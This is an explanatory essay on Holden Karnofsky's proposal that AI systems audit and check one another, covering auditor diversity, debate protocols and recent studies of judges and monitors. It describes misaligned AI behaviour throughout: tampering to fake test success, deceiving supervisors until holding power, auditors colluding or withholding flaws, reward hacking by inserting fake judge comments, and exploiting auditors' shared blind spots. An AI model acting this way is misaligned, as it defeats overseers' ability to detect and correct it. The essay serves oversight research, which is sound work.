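# Holden Karnofsky's hope for AI checks and balances

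## What Karnofsky proposed and the problem it answers

AI checks and balances is Holden Karnofsky's name for using AI systems with different incentives and abilities to critique, audit and supervise one another. He suggested that humans might stay in charge of very capable AI even if they could not trust any single system, because other systems would be rewarded for finding and explaining its faults. He set this out in two essays in 2022, a long one for researchers in August and a shorter one for general readers in December. He called it a hope, and both essays discussed ways it could fail.

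Karnofsky is a philanthropist who turned to AI safety. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In the December essay, *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes, he disclosed that his wife Daniela was president and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and that he sat on the board of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose research the essay discusses. He joined Anthropic himself in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025).

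### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

Developers train AI systems largely by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a supervisor (a person, an automated score or a mix of the two) rates the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the system to make well-rated behaviour more likely. After enough rounds, the system is good at the task, but nobody can say much about how it does it. Karnofsky's example is the chess program AlphaZero. Engineers who look inside it find a vast set of numbers, not a rule about protecting the queen.

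The rating is the weak point because a supervisor can only reward what looks good. In the August essay, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky gave the example of an AI that writes software. If its code tampers with the development environment so that the program seems to run better than it does, and the supervisor does not notice, the tampering earns a high rating. Training then strengthens the tampering, and may strengthen a general habit of looking for things that supervisors miss. Enough of this could produce misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

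The obvious remedy is to penalise bad behaviour wherever it turns up, but a system can avoid the penalties either by behaving well or by misbehaving only when nobody can catch or stop it. These look the same in a test. Karnofsky called this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. He also described the King Lear problem, in which an AI's behaviour while humans hold power over it may be a poor guide to how it will behave once it holds power over them, and nobody can cleanly test this in advance.

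Karnofsky illustrated the difficulty with a story from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the fortune and act as a parent, and must choose using a work trial or interview the child designs, without CVs or references. The money attracts many applicants. Some are saints, who want to help. Some are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run even where that does lasting harm. Others are schemers, who want the wealth and power. All of them have reason to do well, and most competent adults can pass a test that an eight-year-old can invent and mark, whatever their motives. The sycophants matter as much as the schemers, because an AI system that learned from human approval could become a sycophant without ever forming a secret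 plan.

### Three hopes

Karnofsky saw three ways out for the child. The first is to read the candidates' minds. For AI this means "digital neuroscience", inspecting a system's internal workings to learn what it believes and aims at. He gave a basic version of this about even odds if transformative AI (roughly, AI that could automate and greatly speed up scientific research) was less than ten years away. The second is to hire someone with restricted authority or knowledge. This corresponds to limited AI, such as a system that cares only about the next few hours, or one that is good at safety research but ignorant of human psychology. The third, which corresponds to AI checks and balances, is to have the candidates examine each other, so that the child only has to verify some basic facts. A simple case would be to train some systems to find and patch the security holes that others might exploit.

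Karnofsky's other two hopes would both help AI checks and balances work. An auditor here is an AI system that earns reward for finding and explaining problems in another system's work or behaviour. It would have far better evidence if it could look inside the other system. Without that, Karnofsky noted, AIs would have to argue about each other purely from behaviour and incentives. Limited AI could supply safer auditors. If an auditor's goals extend only a few hours ahead, another system has little to offer it in return for silence, though the same limits may make it easier to fool.

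### Magma, and why checks and balances were central

Karnofsky wrote the August essay, the fuller source, as a "nearcast", asking what could be done if the decisive events came very soon, in a world much like that of 2022. He imagines an AI company called Magma, a name he took from Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, using human feedback on a wide range of tasks. It also has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. Magma's own AI may be misaligned and seize control if the company goes ahead, but if it holds back, a less careful company may run the same risk with fewer precautions. So Magma looks for AI that is safe enough to use on the problem, for instance to do safety research or help governments detect dangerous systems.

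Karnofsky credited a large amount of the essay's content to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. He based the essay heavily on conversations with them and with Cotra, and took its background assumptions from Cotra's account of how an AI takeover could come about.

Most of Magma's difficulties arise because its supervisors have to keep up with the AI systems they supervise. Karnofsky described the goal as keeping supervision "competitive", so that AI systems rarely or never succeed in deceiving their supervisors. Researchers usually discuss this as scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for humans to check unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

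Karnofsky made checks and balances "a central element" of Magma's approach because the company could use them for so many of its other tasks. AI auditors could flag a deceptive answer before a supervisor rewards it, search for the unusual inputs that make another system misbehave, or give code that had already passed as safe a hundred times the normal scrutiny. Human staff could do some of this, but a company cannot add staff as fast as it can add AI systems. With AI auditors, safety work could grow along with the systems that need checking.

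He also listed the success of checks and balances among the key open questions, and thought it would matter most in the middle of three scenarios. In the easiest, training seldom produces AI that behaves well only in order to score well, which he called "playing the training game". Developers can then train out bad behaviour as they see it and track their progress with ordinary testing. In the hardest, AI quickly becomes far more capable than its supervisors, and such systems could fake both good behaviour and their criticisms of each other. Karnofsky doubted that anything on his list would rescue Magma in that case. By default he expected something in between, where the training game is reasonably likely but supervisors still have a chance of keeping up with the AI's capabilities. If checks and balances work there, AI could do much of the work of making later AI safe, or could produce warnings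 compelling enough to buy time. If they fail, he expected reliable supervision to become very hard.

### What the scheme needs, and how much he claimed for it

For checks and balances to work, auditors have to find the problems that matter, including ones no human would notice. Humans have to be able to adjudicate, or decide which of two disagreeing AI systems is right. Other AI systems can help, but a human has to make the final decision until there is an AI system that people have good grounds to trust. The AI systems also must not collude, meaning cooperate to keep humans from learning about a problem that one of them stood to gain by reporting.

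Karnofsky treated adjudication and collusion as the main pitfalls. He was more hopeful about finding problems, because he thought even colluding auditors would probably report some real security holes while hiding the most important ones. He also did not think Magma needed an airtight arrangement. A small rise in the chance of getting caught could make deception much less worthwhile, and if humans were swamped by AI disputes they could not settle, that would at least be good evidence of a serious problem. This is in some tension with his point that the pitfalls might appear only late, as AI grows more advanced. A single phase in which AIs coordinate and corrupt their own training could be enough to undo the earlier successes. An arrangement that works most of the time deters a system that expects to be caught much better than it deters a system that can wait.

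In both essays, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident enough to put the odds of AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Those odds take into account everything developers might try, and he gave no separate figure for the success of checks and balances. He also thought that the hopes look much better if AI projects move cautiously than if they race. Caution matters because audits cost money, disputes between AIs can take time to settle, and a warning is of no use to a company that will not act on it. When an audit turns up a problem, Magma is supposed to conclude that its methods are failing and warn others. Penalising the particular fault and moving on would be quicker, which gives a company in a race a reason to prefer it.

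*Response to Holden's alignment plan*, a critique from December 2022, argues more broadly that it would be dangerous to copy the design of human institutions without first having a theory of what makes a system trustworthy. Those institutions already use tools like these on people: managers try to understand what motivates employees, restrict what they may do, and set up separate departments and review boards to watch for misconduct. It contends that the net effect of all these institutions has nevertheless been to raise the risk to humanity's survival year by year.

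This objection is not a very strong reason to doubt that auditors can catch a deceptive AI. Review boards do catch misconduct, and they were never meant to make civilisation safe. A developer can also do things to an AI auditor that no employer can do to an employee, such as removing random facts from what it knows or examining its internal states. The objection is stronger when applied to Magma itself, because having a company's AI systems check one another does not constrain the company.

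### One developer's systems or a whole society's

Karnofsky's proposal is mainly a way for one developer to supervise its own AI systems. The developer chooses the auditors, sets their rewards and decides what each of them may see. The phrase "checks and balances" can also suggest something wider, that AI systems belonging to rival companies and countries will limit each other's power, much as rival states do, but nobody has this kind of control over those rival systems.

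Karnofsky comes close to the wider idea once in his discussion of checks and balances. He suggested that Magma could deploy systems that vary so much that they are unlikely to all coordinate. This would make it harder for any given set of misaligned systems to bring down civilisation, even if humans could not tell which side of an AI disagreement was right.

Karnofsky also holds a version of the wider view, but he argued for it separately and from a different premise. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), he imagined a future in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with criminals today. That future depends on most AIs behaving well, whereas checks and balances inside a company are supposed to help before anyone knows whether any of its AIs behave well.

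### Karnofsky's later remarks

Karnofsky returned to the idea in a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. The host read out a passage from "Less Dignity, More Hope", a document Karnofsky had shared privately. In it, he imagines wanting to take over the world while three other AIs of varying ability and trustworthiness watch him and someone probes his brain with even modest success. He wrote that he would feel his cause was "pretty hopeless". He granted that a sufficiently superintelligent AI could get around all this and collude effectively, but he thought that would require capabilities far above human level, and he expected to get a lot of useful work out of AI before then.

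This is recognisably the 2022 scheme, but Karnofsky now relied on it less. When the host asked whether this was how he pictured alignment, he replied that it was only part of his model, and that a significant part was that AIs might not seek power at all. He had earlier assumed that developers would reward AI for long, open-ended projects, such as making money by any means, and that this would lead it to seek power. By 2025 he had seen developers get further than he expected with short, narrow tasks, many of them in programming.

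Such training did lead to reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score by exploiting errors in the grading instead of doing the task well. Karnofsky said that current AIs were not aligned. But he saw few signs of AIs trying to gather money or power, though he did not know whether that would last as the tasks got longer. His view had moved some way towards the happier case in the August essay, where the training game is uncommon and checks and balances serve as a backstop.

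He had also become more hopeful about research. In 2022 he worried that AI was still too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He now said that since about 2023 they had had access to systems capable enough to show early versions of the real problems, but not so capable that nobody could detect them misbehaving.

In the same interview he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10, but he still thought a good outcome somewhat more likely than not. 80,000 Hours summarised his estimate as roughly a 50% chance even if humanity stays reckless, which is well inside the range he had given in 2022. By the time he gave this estimate, he worked at a leading AI company and had a large financial stake in it through his wife.

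## How auditors with different rewards are meant to catch problems

Karnofsky's simplest example is about security flaws in software. In a footnote to the Cold Takes essay, he works through it in three steps, each giving an AI less to gain from keeping quiet about a flaw.

In the first step, a misaligned AI finds a weakness in a computer system. Often it is clear that something is wrong but not how anyone could exploit it. The AI can remember the flaw and wait until the circumstances are right and it knows of enough other flaws to use them together. It loses nothing by waiting, because nobody is rewarding it for reporting flaws.

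Next, developers train another AI and reward it only for finding and patching flaws. Revealing a flaw raises its score more than almost anything else it could do. If it reveals none, it immediately gets a terrible score, while the benefit of staying silent is distant and uncertain. The argument does not depend much on the auditor's goals, because an auditor that habitually withheld flaws would score badly, and training would push against the habit.

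Finally, several such AIs search the same software, and to get even a moderate score, each has to find something the others missed. An AI that keeps a flaw secret can use it only until somebody patches it, and any of the others may report it first. If the AIs differ enough, none can confidently predict what the others will do, so none can count on a flaw staying secret.

Karnofsky also noted that AI auditors are most likely to find the flaws that AI notices much more easily than humans do, which are probably the ones to worry about most. The argument is weakest for an auditor that reports many ordinary flaws but withholds one or two valuable ones. Its score would barely drop, so exposing those flaws would depend on another auditor finding them.

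### Other jobs, and how able an auditor must be

An auditor could look for security flaws and for inputs that make other systems misbehave. It could also criticise another AI's plan and explain how it might lead to unintended results. Random audits could look for signs that apparently good behaviour was deceptive. Karnofsky suggested re-examining episodes from early in training, using AI help that was not available then. An auditor could also examine another system's internal states and explain to people whether those states contain evidence of dangerous aims.

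Karnofsky distinguished between using checks on an AI's internal states in training and using them only in tests. If developers penalise an AI whenever its internal states look dishonest, they may teach it to disguise them. An AI that has only been tested this way has had no opportunity to learn that, so the checks will probably reveal any problem that exists.

In each job, the audited AI earns reward for giving an answer that people rate highly, and the auditor earns reward for arguing convincingly that a highly rated answer is misleading.

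Karnofsky argued that an auditor does not have to be cleverer than the system it audits, so developers would not need a trustworthy superhuman AI before they could check a superhuman AI. If an AI can see ways of deceiving people that people cannot see, the auditor needs only the same unusual abilities, and a system that "thinks like" the first may well have them. Developers can also give the auditor more computing power. Karnofsky added that audits can teach a system to fool human auditors, but that fooling AI auditors may be harder to learn because it would be more like fooling copies of itself.

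The idea that auditors with different rewards can catch problems seems right for deliberate deception. A system that exploits a loophole has noticed it, so an auditor of similar ability could notice it too, given the same information. The idea is much less convincing for mistakes. If a system writes dangerous code without recognising the danger, a similar auditor may also miss it and approve the code.

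### Making auditors differ

Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to vary their auditors, and he listed several ways to do it.

| What differs | How developers could vary it |
|---|---|
| Reward | One auditor makes the best case it can that another AI is being deceptive, while another simply answers whether it is. Some lose heavily for false alarms, others for missing a flaw that came to light in another way. |
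| Size | Some auditors are larger models or run on more computing power. |
| Access | Some can see another system's internal states. Some lack random facts, or run with random parts of the model disabled. |
| Deliberate limits | Some care only about the near future, or earn reward for plans that make sense to people, whatever the results. |
| Training run | Developers train one model several times from different random starting points. They look for versions that agree on well-understood cases and disagree where the best answer is unclear. |
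| Known alignment | A weaker system that developers have good reason to trust helps to check a more powerful one. |

Retraining the same model is probably the least reliable of these, since every version may learn from the same data.

Giving auditors different rewards should make it harder for them to coordinate, and more likely that one of them notices what the others miss. It also lets developers respond differently to warnings from different auditors. Karnofsky expected some auditors to be "high-precision", meaning they seldom raise false alarms, so a single warning could be enough to catch a threat. Others would raise many false alarms, but developers could still run these in large numbers and become more cautious as the warnings increase.

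### What five auditors catch

Differences between auditors can matter a lot. Suppose, as an invented example, that five auditors each catch a problem 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one catches it about 83% of the time.

Now suppose that the auditors share a blind spot covering 40% of problems, and that each catches half of the rest. Each auditor still catches 30% of all problems, so they would look as good as before if tested one at a time. Together, though, the five catch 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or 58%. Adding more auditors with the same blind spot can never raise this above 60%.

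Whether a 58% chance of detection is enough to deter misconduct depends on what the audited system stands to gain and lose. Let G be its gain from undetected misconduct, L its loss if an auditor catches it, and p the chance of detection. On average, the system gains from misconduct when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, and loses once p exceeds G/(G + L). If G is four times L, that threshold is 80%. Five auditors would just about deter this system if they were independent, but not if they had the shared blind spot.

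This calculation partly supports Karnofsky's claim that the setup need not be airtight. With a single auditor, the system gains an average of 2.5 times L from misconduct. With five auditors that share a blind spot, it gains 1.1 times L, and with five independent auditors it takes a small loss. So leaky auditing does lower the return a great deal, as he said, and if the gain and the loss were equal, a 58% chance of detection would be enough to deter misconduct. But the required chance rises as the potential gain grows relative to the loss. A system that stood to gain a hundred times what it could lose would go ahead unless the chance of detection was above 99%, and a system with a real prospect of taking control of the world might be in roughly that position.

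The 58% is also an average: the five auditors catch 97% of problems outside the blind spot and none inside it. If a system can tell where the blind spot is, perhaps by noticing what past audits flagged, it can keep to it and escape detection every time. Karnofsky's best answer is that varied auditors make it hard for a system to work out its chances of being caught. That should deter a system with a lot to lose, but it does less to deter one that expects developers to replace it soon anyway.

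Besides providing deterrence, auditors that exposed 58% of serious problems would give Magma ample evidence that its methods were failing. But they would also raise false alarms. If each of the five independently flags 5% of sound work, together they flag about 23% of it, and somebody has to decide which warnings are real.

### Whether real models share their mistakes

Karnofsky had little experimental work to draw on in 2022. His Cold Takes essay cited a study by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which an AI trained to criticise its own answers produced criticisms that helped people rate those answers more accurately. The auditor and the system it audited were the same model, which supports his view that a useful auditor need not be more capable than its target. But this is also the extreme case of an auditor built like its target, so the study is not evidence that several auditors would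 catch problems the others miss.

Goel and colleagues argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that similarity between capable models is a problem for oversight in general. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured what extra judges add. They tested 16 small models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. Each judge was given a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and marked the solution right or wrong. The best judge, Phi-4, was correct 89.55% of the time over nearly 65,000 judgements.

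They then formed all ten panels of three from the five best judges and let the majority decide. The best panel scored 89.61%, a gain of 0.06 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points. The top judges shared most of their mistakes, so majority voting rarely helped.

Laddha and colleagues also give the formula behind this. The variance of the panel's error is proportional to ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K, where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If three judges' errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance is a third of a single judge's. As ρ approaches 1, the benefit of adding judges disappears. When judges criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own, even the best group scored 0.77 points below the same model judging alone, apparently because judges could abandon a right verdict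 after seeing a confident wrong one.

The judges were small models that were given the correct answer, which an auditor of new AI work would not have, and the five best came from only two model families. Karnofsky's scheme also does not require a majority vote, because Magma could investigate a warning from a single auditor even if the others disagreed. Still, the result is a good reason not to measure safety by the number of auditors. Panels whose judges make less similar errors might do better, but to pick them developers would have to know which cases each judge gets wrong, which they do not know once the judges are in use.

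### The security example in 2026

AI now does the security work from Karnofsky's example on a large scale. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding software vulnerabilities, language models found under 20% at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gives outside partners its models to find and fix flaws. By 2 November its public count was 37,966 findings.

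Fixes have come much more slowly than findings. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in which Anthropic has published part of its count. After VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn entries, 5,276 findings remained, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The ledger listed 217 of them as fixed. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers and had yet to report the remaining 193. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's total grew by nearly 12,000 findings.

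The 217 figure is probably too low. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, noted that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch in their own software. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the number of confirmed patches at 629, which is still small compared with the number of reports.

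Part of the delay comes from human checking. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Some of the work then falls on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Poireault. Karnofsky's auditor is rewarded for finding and patching flaws. In practice, AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still have to confirm many of them and see that the repairs go in.

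The third step of his argument, that competition makes a secret less valuable, looks more promising. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it discloses a serious flaw. One reason is that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. An AI that kept flaws secret would face the same risk of another model finding them. But this overlap is also a worry for auditing, because models that find the same flaws may also miss the same ones, and nobody can count the flaws that every model misses.

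All of this is evidence that the models can find flaws. The ledger lists what they reported, and there is no sign that they stood to gain by leaving anything out, so we can't tell from it whether an AI would report a flaw it had a reason to hide.

### Auditors that can look inside

Access to internal states has improved a lot since Karnofsky wrote. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models to translate another model's internal activity into text. The first model turns a snapshot of that activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. Both start as copies of the model under study, so they are about as close to "thinking like" it as an auditor can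 be.

An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release used the method to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with the method also did better than other agents at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a description can be plausible but wrong.

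In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team now considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey gave the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor that can read only what a system writes will therefore have less evidence to work with.

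### Flint's objection

In *Response to Holden's alignment plan*, Alex Flint doubted that tools like these would be enough, since human institutions already use them and have not made humanity safer. He added that checks on people also create bureaucratic mazes that block much useful work. He compared humanity to people on a sinking ship whose holes keep getting bigger, and wrote that it would be strange for them to take on highly intelligent new passengers and organise them the way they had organised themselves. He thought Karnofsky's approach could work with the right tools, but that without a theory of trustworthiness, developers can only use trial and error and copy past methods.

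A commenter replied that developers can combine these methods with AI training techniques that can't be used on people, and that most human organisations were never meant to promote human flourishing.

The first reply has become stronger since 2022, as no employer can translate an employee's unspoken thoughts into text. But human reviewers have the advantage of having led separate lives, while a company's AI auditors may be near-copies of one another. The second reply is fair, though it removes a reason for pessimism without giving much reason for confidence. Neither reply supplies the theory that Flint asked for. The example of the five auditors shows why developers might want one, since testing auditors one at a time doesn't reveal whether they share a large blind spot.

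## Whether humans can tell which AI is right

An auditor's warning is useful only if somebody can tell whether it is true. Suppose one AI system reports that another is deceiving its developers, and the accused system denies it. At least one of them is wrong, possibly on purpose, and a person has to decide which. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky returned to the eight-year-old with the trillion-dollar company. The child has asked adult A to watch adult B for deceit, and A says B is lying, which B denies. Karnofsky thought it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out the truth.

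People can settle some disputes by checking the facts. If an auditor claims to have found an input that makes another system misbehave, anyone can run the input and see. But Karnofsky thought most disputes might be harder, either because people cannot follow the subject or because AIs learn to make arguments that persuade people whether or not the arguments are true. If misleading arguments win even when a valid reply is available, he expected checks and balances to be "an uphill battle", and developers would also unknowingly reward many wrong answers in training.

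### Debate and its central claim

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to help the judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, and training makes both better at winning. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debate.

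In their example, two AIs debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They go on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has to weigh only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not everything that anyone could say about Alaska and Bali.

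A short debate might settle a very large question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2^100, a range far too large to count through. Bob thinks her figure is wrong, so she must split it into a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half to dispute next. After a hundred halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. Without an opponent, an AI could convince the same judge only of answers that come with a proof short enough to check directly.

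Real debaters are not perfect, and the method depends on the three researchers' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting, and they worried that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Their own test used an AI judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. But neither debater could lie about what a pixel showed, whereas in most arguments people can also lie about the evidence.

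Karnofsky listed debate as one of several ways to reward AI accurately, and his scheme also includes patching, audits and varied systems. A deceptive answer that persuades a judge in one debate may therefore still fail a later check. But when the systems disagree and no test can show which is right, a person has to choose between their arguments, and the research on debate is the best guide to how well people would do that.

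### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a problem they found when they tried debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with an example about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor x to identify it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The honest debater can only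 guess, will probably pick a range that contains no factor, and will then lose even though both debaters know the argument is wrong. The judge could run the test too in this case, but there may be no such test for a long argument that some plan is safe.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy called prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that part until they reach a question small enough for a human to judge. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

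Suppose Alice has split a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. If Alice says this is too low for a part, she gains 0.25 when that part is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Alice can gain from a hidden flaw only if she knows where it is, and then Bob can find it too, with not much more computing power than she has.

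That guarantee holds only if Alice splits each claim into just a few parts. The bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is about 4,000 for four parts and more than a billion for ten.

Bob can also attack a sound argument by giving many of its parts low probabilities, so an honest Alice needs an argument that small doubts do not overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has ρ = 10. The proof guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument d levels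 deep, so the guaranteed reward is tiny when an argument is both fragile and deep.

If Alice cannot find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it makes the method better suited to claims with many separate pieces of evidence than to long chains of reasoning. The proof also assumes that people judge the last small question correctly.

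### People as judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested how well people judge AI debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) divided 507 people among five conditions. The questions covered ten little-known developments in science and technology, and by design about half of the judges started with a false belief about their topic. In the debate condition, each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single AI argued for either the true or the false statement while the judge asked it questions. Accuracy in that condition barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

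This is decent evidence that hearing both sides helps people. But after the debate the judges were still wrong on more than four questions in ten, and random guessing would be wrong on about five. The debate group also happened to start ten points below the single-advocate group, so its gain overstates the difference between the two methods. Afterwards the groups were about nine points apart.

A developer might get more accurate verdicts from such judges by using only the confident ones, or by combining several. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy.

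In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win by manipulation. They had AI write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: exploiting first impressions, arguing at length, committing logical fallacies or using needless jargon. The true side used the trick in half of these debates and the false side in the other half. Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though no single trick had a statistically significant effect. Carro's judges were only 7.6 points more accurate than chance.

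However, Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the trick and swayed none the other way. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulation that had already been tested and improved, and clumsier attempts would probably have less effect. This is close to the case that matters for checks and balances, because training also involves testing arguments on a judge and keeping the ones that work. The study doesn't show that AIs would learn these tricks unprompted, because the researchers told the debaters to use them.

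Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick. Those who could were less likely to side with the trickster (48% against 63%), so training judges to recognise manipulation might help. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. Each story always used the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

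### AI judges and critics that learn to win

There will be far too many disputes for people to judge them all. Irving and colleagues suggested training models to predict human verdicts and having those models judge most debates. Carro and colleagues therefore also ran their experiment on AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three, as one would expect if the judges share blind spots.

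*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, and also acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the answer's author. (The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.) In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

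The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what it said. In the three successful pairings, judges nearly always did their own checking. In one of the two unsuccessful pairings, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, mostly summarised the critic's claims, so its rate of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. It does support Karnofsky's view that an auditor need not be cleverer than the system it audits, though the auditor has to be better than the judge, and the judge still has to check the auditor's claims.

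In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained critics to win, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. Without a critic, the model being trained soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic.

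They then trained the model to play both author and critic. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. This compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between those two, or about two percentage points. Staying near the peak probably matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training.

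These results depended on word limits. In early runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach AIs to exploit the judge unless developers impose some restriction of this kind.

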